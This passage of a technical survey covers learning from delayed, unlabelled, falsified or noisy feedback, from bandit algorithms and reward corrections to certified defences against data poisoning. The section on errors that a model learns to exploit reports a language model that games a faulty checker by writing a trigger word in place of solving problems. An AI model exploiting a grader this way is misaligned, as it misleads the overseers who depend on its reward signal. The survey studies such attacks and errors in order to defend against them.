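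In each round, Prudent-Banker follows an exploring algorithm with probability α and the baseline otherwise. Let R be an upper bound on the exploring algorithm's regret, which is of order √T + √Λ. The first phase uses α = 1/R, so the expected loss compared with the baseline is at most about 1. If it then becomes clear from the results that the baseline is worse than another strategy, the learner doubles α and starts a new phase.

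Hu and colleagues prove that gains from earlier phases offset possible losses in later ones. The first three phases, if they end in this way, gain at least 1, 2 and 4 over the baseline. The fourth can lose at most 8, so a learner that finishes training in that phase has lost at most 8 − 7 = 1 overall.

Outstanding results can distort this calculation, because the baseline may look worse than it is until they arrive. The algorithm therefore requires stronger evidence before it increases α. To have n results outstanding at once, the adversary needs a total delay of at least 1 + 2 + … + n, so with Λ = 5,050 it can have at most 100. The extra evidence required is 2n/q, which is 2,000 when n = 100 and q = 0.1, so the learner may take longer to abandon a poor baseline.

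Since Λ is unknown, the algorithm starts with an estimate of 1. Whenever the total recorded delay exceeds the estimate, the algorithm restarts with a new estimate of twice that total. According to the abstract, regret against the baseline is constant, but the theorem's bound grows with the logarithm of Λ when there are delays.

The safety guarantee increases regret against the best arm. Up to logarithmic factors, this regret is of order √(T/q) + √(Λ/q), and Hu and colleagues prove that no algorithm with the same guarantee can do substantially better. With 100 arms and a baseline that picks them equally often, q is 0.01 and the delay term is about 10√Λ, compared with about 2.1√Λ in the lower bound without a safety requirement.

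In simulations with 100 arms and 50,000 rounds, the learner's loss relative to the baseline stayed bounded under random delays, including some very long ones. The baseline picked the best arm about 90% of the time, so it was hard to beat. Hu and colleagues did not test an adversary that chose delays to provoke restarts.

### Feedback without a label

All the methods so far depend on a label that links each reward to the action that produced it. Without it, the learner may see only a total. *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a manager who advertises on radio, television and the web, and sees total sales but not which advert produced them. Researchers call such feedback anonymous, and also composite if the effect of one action can arrive in several parts.

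In *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) study the easier case in which each arm has a fixed average reward and the delays are random. At the end of each round, the learner sees only the sum of the rewards that arrived in that round. If the learner knows the average delay, or an upper limit on it, the delay adds a fixed amount to the regret instead of multiplying it. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give the order of this bound, for A arms and T rounds, as A × ((ln T)/gap + average delay), where the gap is the difference in average reward between the best arm and a worse one. Ignoring constants, for two arms with a gap of 0.2 and 10,000 rounds, an average delay of eight rounds raises the bound from about 92 to 108.

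*Stochastic Bandits with Delayed Composite Anonymous Feedback* (2019) extends this work to random rewards that arrive in parts. It shows that the regret of standard bandit methods still grows more slowly than T if the methods run in phases.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues allow an oblivious adversary to choose the losses and to spread each one over the current round and up to δ later ones. Their method replaces the label with repetition:

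1. The learner picks an arm and plays it for at least 2δ + 1 rounds in a row.
2. It ignores the feedback from the early rounds, because losses from the previous arm may still be arriving.
3. It adds up the feedback from the last δ + 1 rounds, all of which comes from the current arm, and divides the sum by 2δ + 1. This keeps the result between 0 and 1.
4. It passes the result to an ordinary bandit algorithm, which chooses the next arm.

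The learner ends each block at random because, if the blocks had a fixed length, the adversary could place large losses in the rounds whose feedback the learner ignores. With δ = 8, a block lasts at least 17 rounds, so the learner can make at most 588 complete decisions in 10,000 rounds.

The table gives the order of the best possible regret for δ = 8 and T = 10,000, without constants and logarithms.

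| | Formula | 10 arms | 100 arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | √(AT) | 316 | 1,000 |
| Late, with labels | √((δ + A)T) | 424 | 1,039 |
| Late, merged and without labels | √((δ + 1)AT) | 949 | 3,000 |

With 100 arms, an eight-round delay hardly increases regret if the feedback has labels, but regret is three times as high without them. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches the last row up to a logarithmic factor, so no algorithm can fully make up for the missing labels.

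The method also requires a known δ. If the true limit is higher than the assumed one, losses from the previous arm contaminate the estimate. *Adaptive Algorithms for Multi-armed Bandit with Composite and Anonymous Feedback* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2020) removes this requirement and also allows an adversary that is not oblivious. According to Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, the resulting bound grows with T^(2/3) instead of √T. Over a million rounds, these terms are 10,000 and 1,000 respectively, before other factors.

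### Unlabelled feedback with changing states

Repetition is harder to use in tasks with changing states, because an agent usually can't stay in the same state for 17 steps. Mondal and Aggarwal (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward*, solve part of this problem by keeping the part of the label that identifies the state. Their learner sees a separate reward total for each state, but not which actions in that state contributed to it. In their example, the state is the product category a customer is searching for on a shopping website. The website records how much the customer spends in each category, but not which list of adverts led to the purchase.

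Their algorithm, DUCRL2, divides training into periods and uses only one action per state in each period. Most of a state's total then comes from that action. Some rewards from the previous period still arrive late, so the algorithm widens its confidence interval for each state-action pair by at most

δ × (number of periods in which the pair occurred) / (number of visits to the pair).

If the learner has visited a pair 1,000 times over ten periods and δ is 8, the extra width is 0.08. A period ends when the learner has visited some pair as many times in that period as in all earlier periods combined, so periods tend to become longer and the correction shrinks.

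The rewards in this model are random and independent from step to step. The regret is of order DS√(AT) + δ(SA)³, where D, the diameter of the task, is the average number of steps the best route takes between the two states that are hardest to connect. Delay affects only the second term, but that term can be large. With ten states, four actions and δ = 8, it is 512,000, so the bound is useful only after more than half a million steps.

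Mondal and Aggarwal say that the case with a single reward total for all states is notoriously difficult to analyse. The learner in the Atari experiments faced a version of this problem in which some rewards were missing altogether.

### Delays that depend on the reward

Good and bad results often take different amounts of time to arrive. A customer may buy a product days after seeing an advert, while the lack of a sale produces no message. An attacker could create a similar pattern by delaying only the rewards it wants to hide.

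Jin and colleagues criticise models in which random delays are independent of the losses, because these exclude this pattern. An oblivious adversary that chooses losses and delays together can link them only partly. In the labelled models above, it sets one delay for each round or episode before the learner acts. It can delay the feedback from a round in which one arm does badly, but the delay can't depend on which arm the learner picks.

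The unlabelled model of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues is more permissive about delays. The adversary decides separately for each arm how to spread that arm's loss over time, so the delay can depend on both the action and the loss.

| | What the learner sees | Can the delay depend on the action? | Can it depend on the learner's history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancewicki, Jin, Kulkarni and their colleagues | Labelled losses | No | No |
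| Hu and colleagues | Labelled losses | No | No |
| Pike-Burke and colleagues | Sum of arriving rewards | No | No |
| Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues | Sum of arriving losses | Yes, up to δ rounds | No |
| Mondal and Aggarwal | One sum per state | Yes | No |

Reward-dependent delays harm learners differently. An exponential-weights learner in effect treats a missing loss as zero, so nothing changes if an attacker holds back a perfect result, whose loss is zero, but holding back a poor arm's bad results makes the arm look better than it is until they arrive. A learner that averages the rewards it has received would be misled in both cases.

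A learner that has trustworthy labels and knows δ can prevent this by using each result exactly δ rounds after its action, even if the result arrived sooner. Every result then has the same effective delay, so the attacker can't influence the learner through timing, even by reacting to its past choices. The loss in performance is the same as under a constant delay, as in the middle row of the table for 10 and 100 arms.

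If δ is unknown or too large for waiting to be practical, the learner needs a bound that covers adaptive delays directly. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) proves one for an adversary that chooses each delay using the feedback that has already arrived, within a limit on Λ.

Waiting does not protect a learner from an attacker who discards rewards selectively. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.5. If the attacker discards 60% of the first arm's successes and none of its failures, the first arm's remaining results average 0.28/0.58, or about 0.48, which makes it look worse than the second.

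## A proof for feedback that is both late and false

The proofs for late feedback assume that every reward is true, and the budget proofs assume that every reward arrives immediately. An attacker who controls the channel could send a few false results and hold back the true ones that would correct them. Oh presented an algorithm for this case, RCDP-UCB, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Its regret bound adds the terms for falsification and delay instead of multiplying them. The proof covers only dueling bandits, which have no changing states.

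### Learning from comparisons

In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options in each round and finds out only which one the user prefers. RLHF also relies on such comparisons, because people often find it easier to compare two answers than to score one.

Each option has d numerical features, and its utility is a weighted sum of them, with weights the learner has to discover. A logistic curve converts the difference in utility between two options into the probability of each answer. Two equally good options each win half the time, and an option whose utility is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time. The regret in a round is the average amount by which the utilities of the two chosen options fall short of the best available.

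The attacker has two budgets:

- It can flip up to C answers. It sees the two options and the true answer before it decides, as in Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, who studied false answers without delay.
- It can delay answers by any number of rounds, as long as the total delay is at most Λ. Each answer still carries the number of its round.

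The model also includes features that appear only after the choice, such as how long a user watched a video. A neural network predicts these from the other features. If its predictions improve quickly enough, the order of the regret bound stays the same.

### How the two harms could multiply

To decide what to explore, the learner measures how unfamiliar a pair of options is. A pair is unfamiliar if its options differ in ways that the learner has rarely tested.

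Regret bounds for such learners multiply the possible error in the estimated weights by the unfamiliarity of the chosen pairs. False answers increase the error. Delay increases the unfamiliarity if the learner counts only comparisons whose answers have arrived, because a pair it has compared 100 times still looks new while the answers are outstanding. The product then contains a term of order C√Λ. With C = 25 and Λ = 10,000, this term is 2,500, whereas C + √Λ is 125.

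Oh avoids the product by using the fact that the learner knows at once which options it has compared, even if the answer is late. Each round works as follows:

1. The learner picks the option with the highest estimated utility. As its rival, it picks the option with the highest total of estimated utility and a bonus for unfamiliarity.
2. It calculates the pair's unfamiliarity u from all earlier comparisons, including those with outstanding answers.
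3. It gives the new record the weight w = min(1, α/u), where α = √d/(C + √Λ).
4. It immediately counts the comparison, with this weight, towards its familiarity with similar pairs.
5. When an answer arrives, the learner finds the matching record and re-estimates the utilities, using the weight it set in step 3.

If x is the list of differences between the two options' features, the unfamiliarity is u = √(xᵀV⁻¹x), where

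V = λI + κ Σ w x xᵀ.

The sum runs over all earlier comparisons, I is the identity matrix, λ is a positive constant and κ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible differences in utility. Di and colleagues had already used this kind of weight to defend against false answers. Oh adds delay to the budget in α and keeps updating V while answers are pending.

If d = 10, C = 25 and Λ = 10,000, then α is √10/125, or about 0.025. A record with an unfamiliarity of 1 gets a weight of 0.025, and one with an unfamiliarity of 0.1 gets 0.25. Only records with an unfamiliarity of 0.025 or less count in full.

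The product of w and u never exceeds α, so no single answer can shift the estimate by more than α in the proof's measure of error. The 25 false answers can shift it by at most 0.63. A total delay of 10,000 can keep about 140 answers outstanding at once, and their effect is of order α√Λ, or 2.53. The two effects add up to 3.16, or √d, which is the same order as the error from ordinary randomness in the answers. This limit also makes the learner learn slowly from unfamiliar pairs, which is why C and √Λ appear in the regret.

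The proof also holds if the attacker reads an answer before choosing its delay. It starts from the random errors in all the true answers, which tend to cancel each other out however the attacker times the answers. It then subtracts the errors in answers that have not yet arrived, assuming the worst case for each.

### The size of the bound

The regret is of order d(√T + C + √Λ). If the delays are random instead of adversarial, their mean replaces √Λ. The table gives the bound for the same example over T = 10,000 rounds, and the lower bound that Oh proves for any algorithm when there are no hidden features. Both omit constants and logarithms.

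| | Cost of learning | Cost of false answers | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCDP-UCB | d√T = 1,000 | dC = 250 | d√Λ = 1,000 | 2,250 |
| Lower bound | d√T = 1,000 | dC = 250 | √(dΛ) = 316 | 1,566 |

If utilities differ by at most 1, regret cannot exceed 10,000, so a bound of 2,250 would be informative. With C√Λ in place of C + √Λ, the bound would be 26,000, which any algorithm would meet.

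The delay term in the lower bound again comes from an attacker who hides all the early answers, here those from the first 140 rounds. In Oh's construction, each feature has a weight of 1/8 or −1/8 at random, so the best option has a utility of √10/8, or about 0.40, while a guess averages zero. The learner therefore loses about 0.40 on each of its two options in each of these rounds, or about 111 in total. It is an open question whether any algorithm can close the remaining gap of √d in the delay term.

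The falsification term comes from a different task, which Di and colleagues constructed. No task in the lower-bound proof combines late and false answers, so the proof shows only that the harm from each is unavoidable separately. The upper bound shows that the two harms do not reinforce each other.

The table also leaves out κ, the slope of the curve at its flattest. Di and colleagues' bound for general curves and Oh's lower bound both grow in proportion to 1/κ. If utilities can differ by up to 4, κ is only about 0.018 for the logistic curve. Dividing 2,250 by this slope gives about 127,000, more than three times the largest possible regret of 40,000. For the logistic curve, Di and colleagues removed κ from the part of their bound that grows with √T. κ remains in the falsification term because an attacker can flip answers where the curve is flattest.

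### What the learner has to know

The formula for w includes neither a record's own delay nor any sign that its answer is false, so the lay summary of Oh's paper is misleading when it describes the algorithm as giving less weight to data that look unreliable because they are late or corrupted. An answer that arrives in the next round gets the same weight as one that arrives 500 rounds late, if the two pairs were equally unfamiliar. The weight limits how much the learner relies on any one answer, without detecting which answers are bad. Ignoring the delay is useful against an adversary, who cannot change a record's weight by changing when its answer arrives.

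The claim that the method handles unknown delays also needs qualification. The learner does not need to know individual delays in advance, but α depends on the total size of the attack. Oh's conference slides describe C and Λ as quantities used in the analysis, not inputs to the algorithm, but the formula for α on the next slide contains both. The exploration bonus also depends on them.

A designer therefore has to choose a value for C + √Λ. If the true value is 125 and the designer assumes 25, α rises to 0.126, and the late and false answers can shift the estimate by about 15.8, five times as much as the bonus allows for. If the designer assumes 500 instead, the guarantee still holds, but the bound rises from 2,250 to 6,000.

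Di and colleagues examined the same problem for false answers alone. If the attacker flips more answers than the designer assumed, their theorem gives only a regret of order T, which is no protection. The procedure of Wei and colleagues, which tests several guesses against one another, does not help here because, as Di and colleagues point out, it works only if the attacker must act before seeing the learner's choice. They also cite a proof by Jiafan He and colleagues that if the attacker sees the choice first, an algorithm that is near-optimal without an attack cannot keep its regret below order T when C is large compared with √T.

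### Simulations of withholding and falsification

Oh simulated 2,000 rounds with ten options per round and ten features visible before the choice, and averaged the results over ten runs. The attacker could flip 25 answers. In one set of runs, it also withheld answers to deprive the learner of data, with delays totalling up to 10,000 rounds. In another, the delays were random and averaged 100 rounds. The withholding attack delays answers by at most five rounds on average, but both kinds of delay count as 100 in the bound, because an attacker can concentrate its delay on a few rounds.

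Oh compared RCDP-UCB with ColSTIM, MaxInP, MaxPairUCB and RCDB. Of these four baselines, only RCDB, by Di and colleagues, protects against false answers. RCDP-UCB had the lowest regret under both kinds of delay, with and without hidden features. It also did better than the baselines on three public data sets, in which the options were records such as e-mails and the class labels determined their utility. Oh reports the results as curves without final values, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

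The theorem guarantees little for runs this short. For ten features and 2,000 rounds, its regret bound is about 1,700, ignoring constants, while the largest possible regret is 2,000 if utilities differ by at most 1. The simulations are therefore the main evidence of how the algorithm performs at this scale.

The comparison with RCDB does not show why RCDP-UCB does better. Oh tuned both robust methods according to theory, but the theory behind RCDB covers only the 25 false answers, while RCDP-UCB uses the full budget of 125. Running RCDB with an assumed budget of 125 would have shown how much of the gain comes just from giving each answer less weight. According to the slides, robustness disappears if the learner calculates its weights only from comparisons whose answers have arrived. That would be good evidence for the central idea, but the paper does not report the experiment.

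The slides also refer to delay-aware baselines, although none of the four was designed for late answers. An algorithm from *Biased Dueling Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (2024) could have served as one, at least for random delays. A more recent candidate comes from Wang's *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026).

The simulated attacker falsifies answers until its budget runs out, delivering them immediately, and delays only true answers, so no answer in the simulations is both late and false. Oh has it falsify first on the grounds that falsification slows learning more than delay does. An attacker that saved its 25 false answers for when they would mislead the learner most might do more damage. The proof covers this kind of attacker, but Oh did not simulate one.

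The simulations also do not test whether the effects of false and delayed feedback on regret add or multiply. Oh does not report the most direct test, which would compare the regret under each kind of attack alone with the regret under both. Some runs varied one budget at a time. When the total delay rose from 3,600 to 10,000, for example, C + √Λ rose only from 85 to 125. In some of these tests, Oh also reduced C from 25 to 20 at the longest delay, which makes the effect of delay harder to isolate.

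### Discarded answers, missing labels and changing states

According to the lay summary, feedback sometimes never arrives. The formal model covers very few such cases, because an answer missing from the first round to the last uses up almost the whole total delay of 10,000. The proof can cover more, because it uses Λ only to limit how many answers can be outstanding at once and doesn't require them ever to arrive. With a direct limit of 100 outstanding answers, the same reasoning gives a bound of the same order even if the attacker discards all 100. But it gives no useful protection against an attacker who discards a fixed share of the answers throughout training.

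Each answer must also stay labelled with its own round, although the proof can tolerate a few mistakes. If the attacker swaps the answers of two rounds, at most two records become false, and each counts as one flip. But if it moves every answer to the next round, and the answers are random and evenly split, about half of the records become false. Over 10,000 rounds, that is about 5,000 flips, compared with a budget of 25.

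The features must be genuine and arrive on time, because the learner uses them to calculate each weight before it receives the feedback. Oh leaves late features for future work. Extending the proof to changing states would be harder still, because false rewards would also distort the values of earlier steps.

No other bandit proof appears to cover feedback that is both delayed and corrupted. Recent work on online convex optimisation, in which the learner repeatedly chooses a point instead of an arm, still treats the two problems separately. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) bounds the harm from delay, and *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization* (Zhang and Cutkosky, 2025) bounds the harm from corruption.

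*Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026) studies asynchronous Q-learning by a group of agents, some of them malicious. "Asynchronous" has the same meaning there as in Maity and Mitra's work and does not refer to late rewards, so the paper does not extend the proof for late and false feedback to changing states.

The closest result that covers both late and false feedback comes from distributed machine learning, where many computers, called workers, train one model together. *Weight for Robustness* (2025) proves that training can converge at the best possible rate even if some workers are slow and others send malicious updates. Its method combines momentum with a weighted average that resists outliers. The attacker controls a limited share of the workers, so the learner can compare their updates with those of honest workers, but a reinforcement learning agent with a single reward channel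 has no second source to compare its rewards with.

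## Experiments on correcting rewards and certifying training data

An agent with a single source of rewards can still correct for false ones if it knows how often they occur. Researchers tested this idea on games in 2018, and others have since applied it to language models whose answers are marked by unreliable programs. Certified training instead leaves the rewards as they are and limits how much any one record can influence the agent.

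### Substitute rewards from an error table

Suppose that every true reward is 1 or 0. A true 1 reaches the learner as a 0 with probability 0.2, and a true 0 reaches it as a 1 with probability 0.1. These probabilities form an error table. The learner needs two substitute numbers, x for an observed 1 and y for an observed 0, whose average equals the true reward in both cases:

- If the true reward is 1, then 0.8x + 0.2y = 1.
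- If the true reward is 0, then 0.1x + 0.9y = 0.

The second equation gives x = −9y. Putting this into the first gives −7y = 1, so y is about −0.14 and x is about 1.29. No single substitute equals the true reward, but the errors cancel out over many steps. In general, if a true 1 becomes a 0 with probability e₁ and a true 0 becomes a 1 with probability e₀, then

x = (1 − e₀) / (1 − e₁ − e₀) and y = −e₀ / (1 − e₁ − e₀).

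In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2018) adapted this correction from methods for learning with mislabelled examples. For rewards with more than two levels, the learner treats the error table as a matrix and inverts it. They proved that Q-learning with substitute rewards converges to Q*.

The substitute rewards add randomness because they lie further apart than the original rewards. In the bound for two reward levels, the amount of data needed grows with 1/(1 − e₁ − e₀)². This factor doubles the data needed in the example and would multiply it by 25 if both error rates were 0.4. If the rates add up to 1, the observed rewards contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

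The correction is not always necessary. In the example, the average observed reward is 0.1 + 0.7 × the true reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged if all episodes have the same length. The correction matters when the agent's choices affect episode length or when there are more than two reward levels.

### Tests in control tasks and Atari games

In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole and earns 1 for every step, up to 200. Wang and colleagues randomly replaced some of these rewards with −1. Once more than half the rewards are −1, the average reward per step is negative, so an agent trained on uncorrected rewards does best by letting the pole fall immediately. At a noise level of 0.7, a DQN scored 17.2 with uncorrected rewards and 185.8 with substitute rewards calculated from the known table of noise probabilities.

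The learner can also estimate the table by taking the most common observed reward for each state-action pair as the true one and counting how often observed rewards differ from it. This works only if each pair always gives the same true reward. The DQN scored 189.3 with an estimated table at the same noise level. This is surprising, because the most common reward is wrong if noise has changed more than half of them.

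Wang and colleagues also trained PPO, a policy-gradient method, on Atari games. With an estimated table, they report average improvements over uncorrected rewards of 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and 80.8% at 30%. The 80.8% figure compares the summed scores of five games, and about 70% of the gain came from Carnival. In Seaquest, the correction reduced the score from 409 to 262.

No attacker took part in these tests. The errors followed a fixed table and did not depend on what the agent had learned. An attacker who knew about the correction could falsify the rewards for one action more often than the table allows. The correction would then increase the damage, because each flip in the example above changes the recorded reward by 1.43 instead of 1.

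*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the error table to continuous rewards. It divides the range of rewards into intervals, and the table gives the probability that a reward moves from one interval to another. These errors can change which policy looks best, but they follow fixed probabilities.

### Language models with imperfect checkers

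In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares a language model's answer with a reference solution, or runs the model's code through tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The program can mistakenly reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive).

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

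*Rate or Fate?* (2026) combines the two rates into one number, J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate, which is the denominator in the substitute-reward formula. J is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. If errors are random, the theory predicts that a model learns more slowly as J falls, learns nothing at J = 0 and gets worse when J is negative.

The table gives results that Gupta and Joshi collected from several studies. The scores are percentages, and rows for different tasks are not comparable.

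| Errors in the reward | Task | Score with errors | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips for 40% of questions | MATH-500 | 72.0 | 75.9 |
| Random, mostly false negatives, J = 0.3 | Writing code | 16.0 | 20.8 |
| Random, mostly false positives, J = 0.3 | Writing code | 14.6 | 20.8 |
| A rule-based checker's own false negatives | Mathematics | 51.8 | 54.5 |
| Any answer containing "python" accepted | Arithmetic | 0.6 | 85.6 |

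Tolerance of false rewards depends on the model. The first row, which suggests great tolerance, is for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

High scores under false rewards can also be misleading. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 from true ones. One explanation is that its training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The explanation is disputed, but it matters for the whole field because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that train a model use one from the Qwen family.

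### Corrections for checker errors

Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each question. The learner subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Answers with a positive result become more likely.

If the learner subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation after the correction, the correction has no effect. The substitutes 1.29 and −0.14 are a scaled and shifted version of 1 and 0, so both pairs give exactly the same results after this step. The correction therefore has to come after it.

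Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The backward correction, which is the substitute reward, needs both the false-positive and false-negative rates. The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. If that rate is 0.2, for example, the learner can give accepted answers a weight of 0.2 and rejected ones a weight of −0.8. Correct answers then get an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Wrong answers get an average of −0.7 if the false-positive rate is 0.1 and −0.5 if it is 0.3, so the false-positive rate changes the size of the average update but not its direction.

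Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending some rejected answers to a second checker. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected answers because of their format. With real checkers, the two corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates both rates from a small set of answers whose correctness is known. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics when a learned model supplies the rewards. The method uses the same two rates for every question, although a checker may make more mistakes on hard ones.

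*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the claim that such training tolerates false rewards. It argues that the data in earlier experiments contained correct answers labelled as wrong. Its own experiments used the model's mistakes as false reference answers. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the average score on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

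The forward correction failed in this setting even with the true error rates, probably because the errors depend on the question. If a question's reference answer is wrong, the checker always rejects the correct answer and always accepts the same wrong one. A correction based on average rates rescales and shifts these rewards but still gives the wrong answer the higher reward. In this study, only rechecking the reference answers solved the problem.

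### Errors that a model learns to exploit

The last row of the table shows a much more harmful kind of error. The checker rewarded any answer containing "python", and the model learned to exploit this and stopped solving the problems. When the checker instead accepted any answer that began with "Certainly", the score stopped rising at 64.3%. When the "python" error occurred only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

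The reward errors in this kind of training resemble an attack more than random noise does, because the model's behaviour determines when they occur. They are not reward poisoning in the strict sense, since nobody tampers with the rewards. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often it occurs at first. They found no test of the backward or forward correction against exploitable errors.

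Some defences repair the checker instead. In one experiment, researchers retrained a language-model checker on the phrases that had fooled it. False positives fell from an average of 655 per training run to 42, and the retraining prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives. However, a new search found phrases that still fooled the retrained checkers in 8.75% to 31% of cases. Of the tests in these experiments, that search comes closest to simulating an attacker who adapts to the defence.

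In the arithmetic experiment, the researchers sometimes replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one. The model that had stopped improving recovered when they used the perfect checker at every tenth step. Preventing a collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger word.

### Falsified preferences

The same arithmetic applies to the human choices used in RLHF, if errors are random. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B in 80% of comparisons, and each recorded choice has a 10% chance of being reversed. A then wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the recorded comparisons. Given the error rate, a learner can recover the original share as (0.74 − 0.1)/(1 − 2 × 0.1) = 80%.

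As with rewards, an attacker could concentrate the errors on one topic, where the correction would be far too weak. There is little evidence on errors of this kind. Gupta and Joshi cite work on preference-based learning in which errors depended on features of the options being compared. In some settings, these errors significantly harmed a leading noise-resistant method, and a method with no explicit defence often did better. The errors were not chosen by an attacker who knew the defence, so these results are only weak evidence about deliberate poisoning.

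### A filter for rewards in a wireless network

The agent in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* controls a transmitter and a building-mounted surface that reflects radio signals around obstacles. Its reward is the total data rate of the receivers, with a penalty for using more energy than the surface has collected. The attacker knows the task and the learning algorithm, and reverses or reduces the reward whenever the agent's recent rewards exceed a threshold.

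The defence works as follows:

1. The learner calculates a mean and standard deviation from its first ten rewards, which must be genuine.
2. It clips each later reward to between −2 and 2.
3. If the clipped reward lies within two standard deviations of the mean, the learner stores it and updates both statistics.
4. Otherwise, it discards the whole transition.

When the attacker reversed signs, the agent achieved a higher and more stable data rate with the defence than without it in simulations averaged over ten runs. The study reports this result only as a curve. A stricter limit of one standard deviation also worked well.

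The study does not report testing the defence against reduced rewards, although these did more damage than reversed signs at one attack threshold. The filter would probably miss many of them. For example, if accepted rewards have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the filter rejects a reward changed from 1.5 to −1.5. If the attacker instead halves the reward to 0.75, the filter accepts it. This lowers the mean slightly and makes the filter more likely to accept the next false reward.

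The study does not describe the attacker as knowing about the filter. An attacker that knew about it could keep every false reward within the accepted range. Even a detected attack does some harm, because the attacker intervenes when the agent is doing well and the learner then discards the transitions most useful for learning. Unlike the trimmed means of Maity and Mitra, the filter uses a single mean for all states and actions, so it may reject a genuine reward from an unusual state.

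The stricter limit could cause problems too. If genuine rewards follow a bell curve, about a third of them lie more than one standard deviation from the mean. Rejecting these would reduce the standard deviation of the accepted rewards, which would narrow the range further.

### COPA and voting among separate policies

Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed data set of recorded episodes, called trajectories. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, developed the first practical way to calculate how many of these trajectories an attacker could change without affecting the agent's choice. Training has three steps:

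1. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to one of, for example, 50 groups. The rule considers only the contents of that trajectory.
2. The learner trains a separate policy on each group.
3. In each state, the policies vote, and the agent takes the action with the most votes.

Adding or removing a trajectory affects only one group and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 35 policies vote to brake and 15 vote to accelerate. An attacker who controls nine groups can at most narrow the vote to 26 to 24, so the agent still brakes. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old one leaves its group and the new one may join another. The certificate in this state therefore covers nine additions or removals, or four replacements.

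The attacker may alter a trajectory in any way, including by moving its rewards to other steps. The attacker may also know the whole defence, including the grouping rule, because the proof assumes that every affected policy votes as the attacker wishes.

Two variants add up votes from several recent states. This helped in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road and the best action often stays the same for many steps. In Breakout and a driving simulation, voting on each state separately was often better.

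COPA can also certify a minimum total reward. The learner works out which actions the attacker could cause in each state, follows every resulting sequence and takes the lowest total reward it finds. This requires an environment without randomness, and the number of sequences grows exponentially. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the search therefore covered only the first 400 of 2,000 steps in Freeway and 75 of 600 in Breakout.

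The defence's drawback is that each policy learns from very little data. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, Freeway had 976 trajectories, so each of the 50 groups contained about 20. With DQN, COPA scored 16.4 on clean data, compared with 20.1 for training without added noise.

### Multi-level certificates from added noise

Liu and colleagues train 50 policies with differential privacy, a technique developed to protect personal data. It adds random noise during training so that no single record can influence the result much. They certify the policies against two kinds of attack, each of which requires its own version of the training algorithm. A transition-level attacker edits individual transitions after recording, while a trajectory-level attacker interferes during recording and can change everything in an episode.

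The first certificate covers the agent's action in a given state. If most of the policies agree and the noise limits how far an attack can shift their votes, the most popular action stays the same. The second certificate covers the average total reward. If the reward lies between 0 and b, then

reward after poisoning ≥ e^(−ε) × (reward without poisoning − bδ).

Here, ε and δ are privacy parameters, and ε is not the corruption fraction. More changed records make ε larger, and more noise makes it smaller. If b = 100, ε = 0.5, δ = 0.001 and the agent earns 80 without poisoning, it will earn at least about 48 after the attack. This certificate also works for random environments and continuous actions, which COPA can't handle.

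The following table shows the results for DQN. The last two columns give the average number of changes that the action certificate allows.

| Game and method | Score on clean data | Changed transitions | Changed trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, no noise | 20.1 | None certified | None certified |
| Freeway, noise 1 | 16.9 | 128.1 | 32.6 |
| Freeway, noise 3 | 16.0 | 160.0 | 102.4 |
| Freeway, COPA | 16.4 | Not applicable | 10.1 |
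| Breakout, no noise | 385.4 | None certified | None certified |
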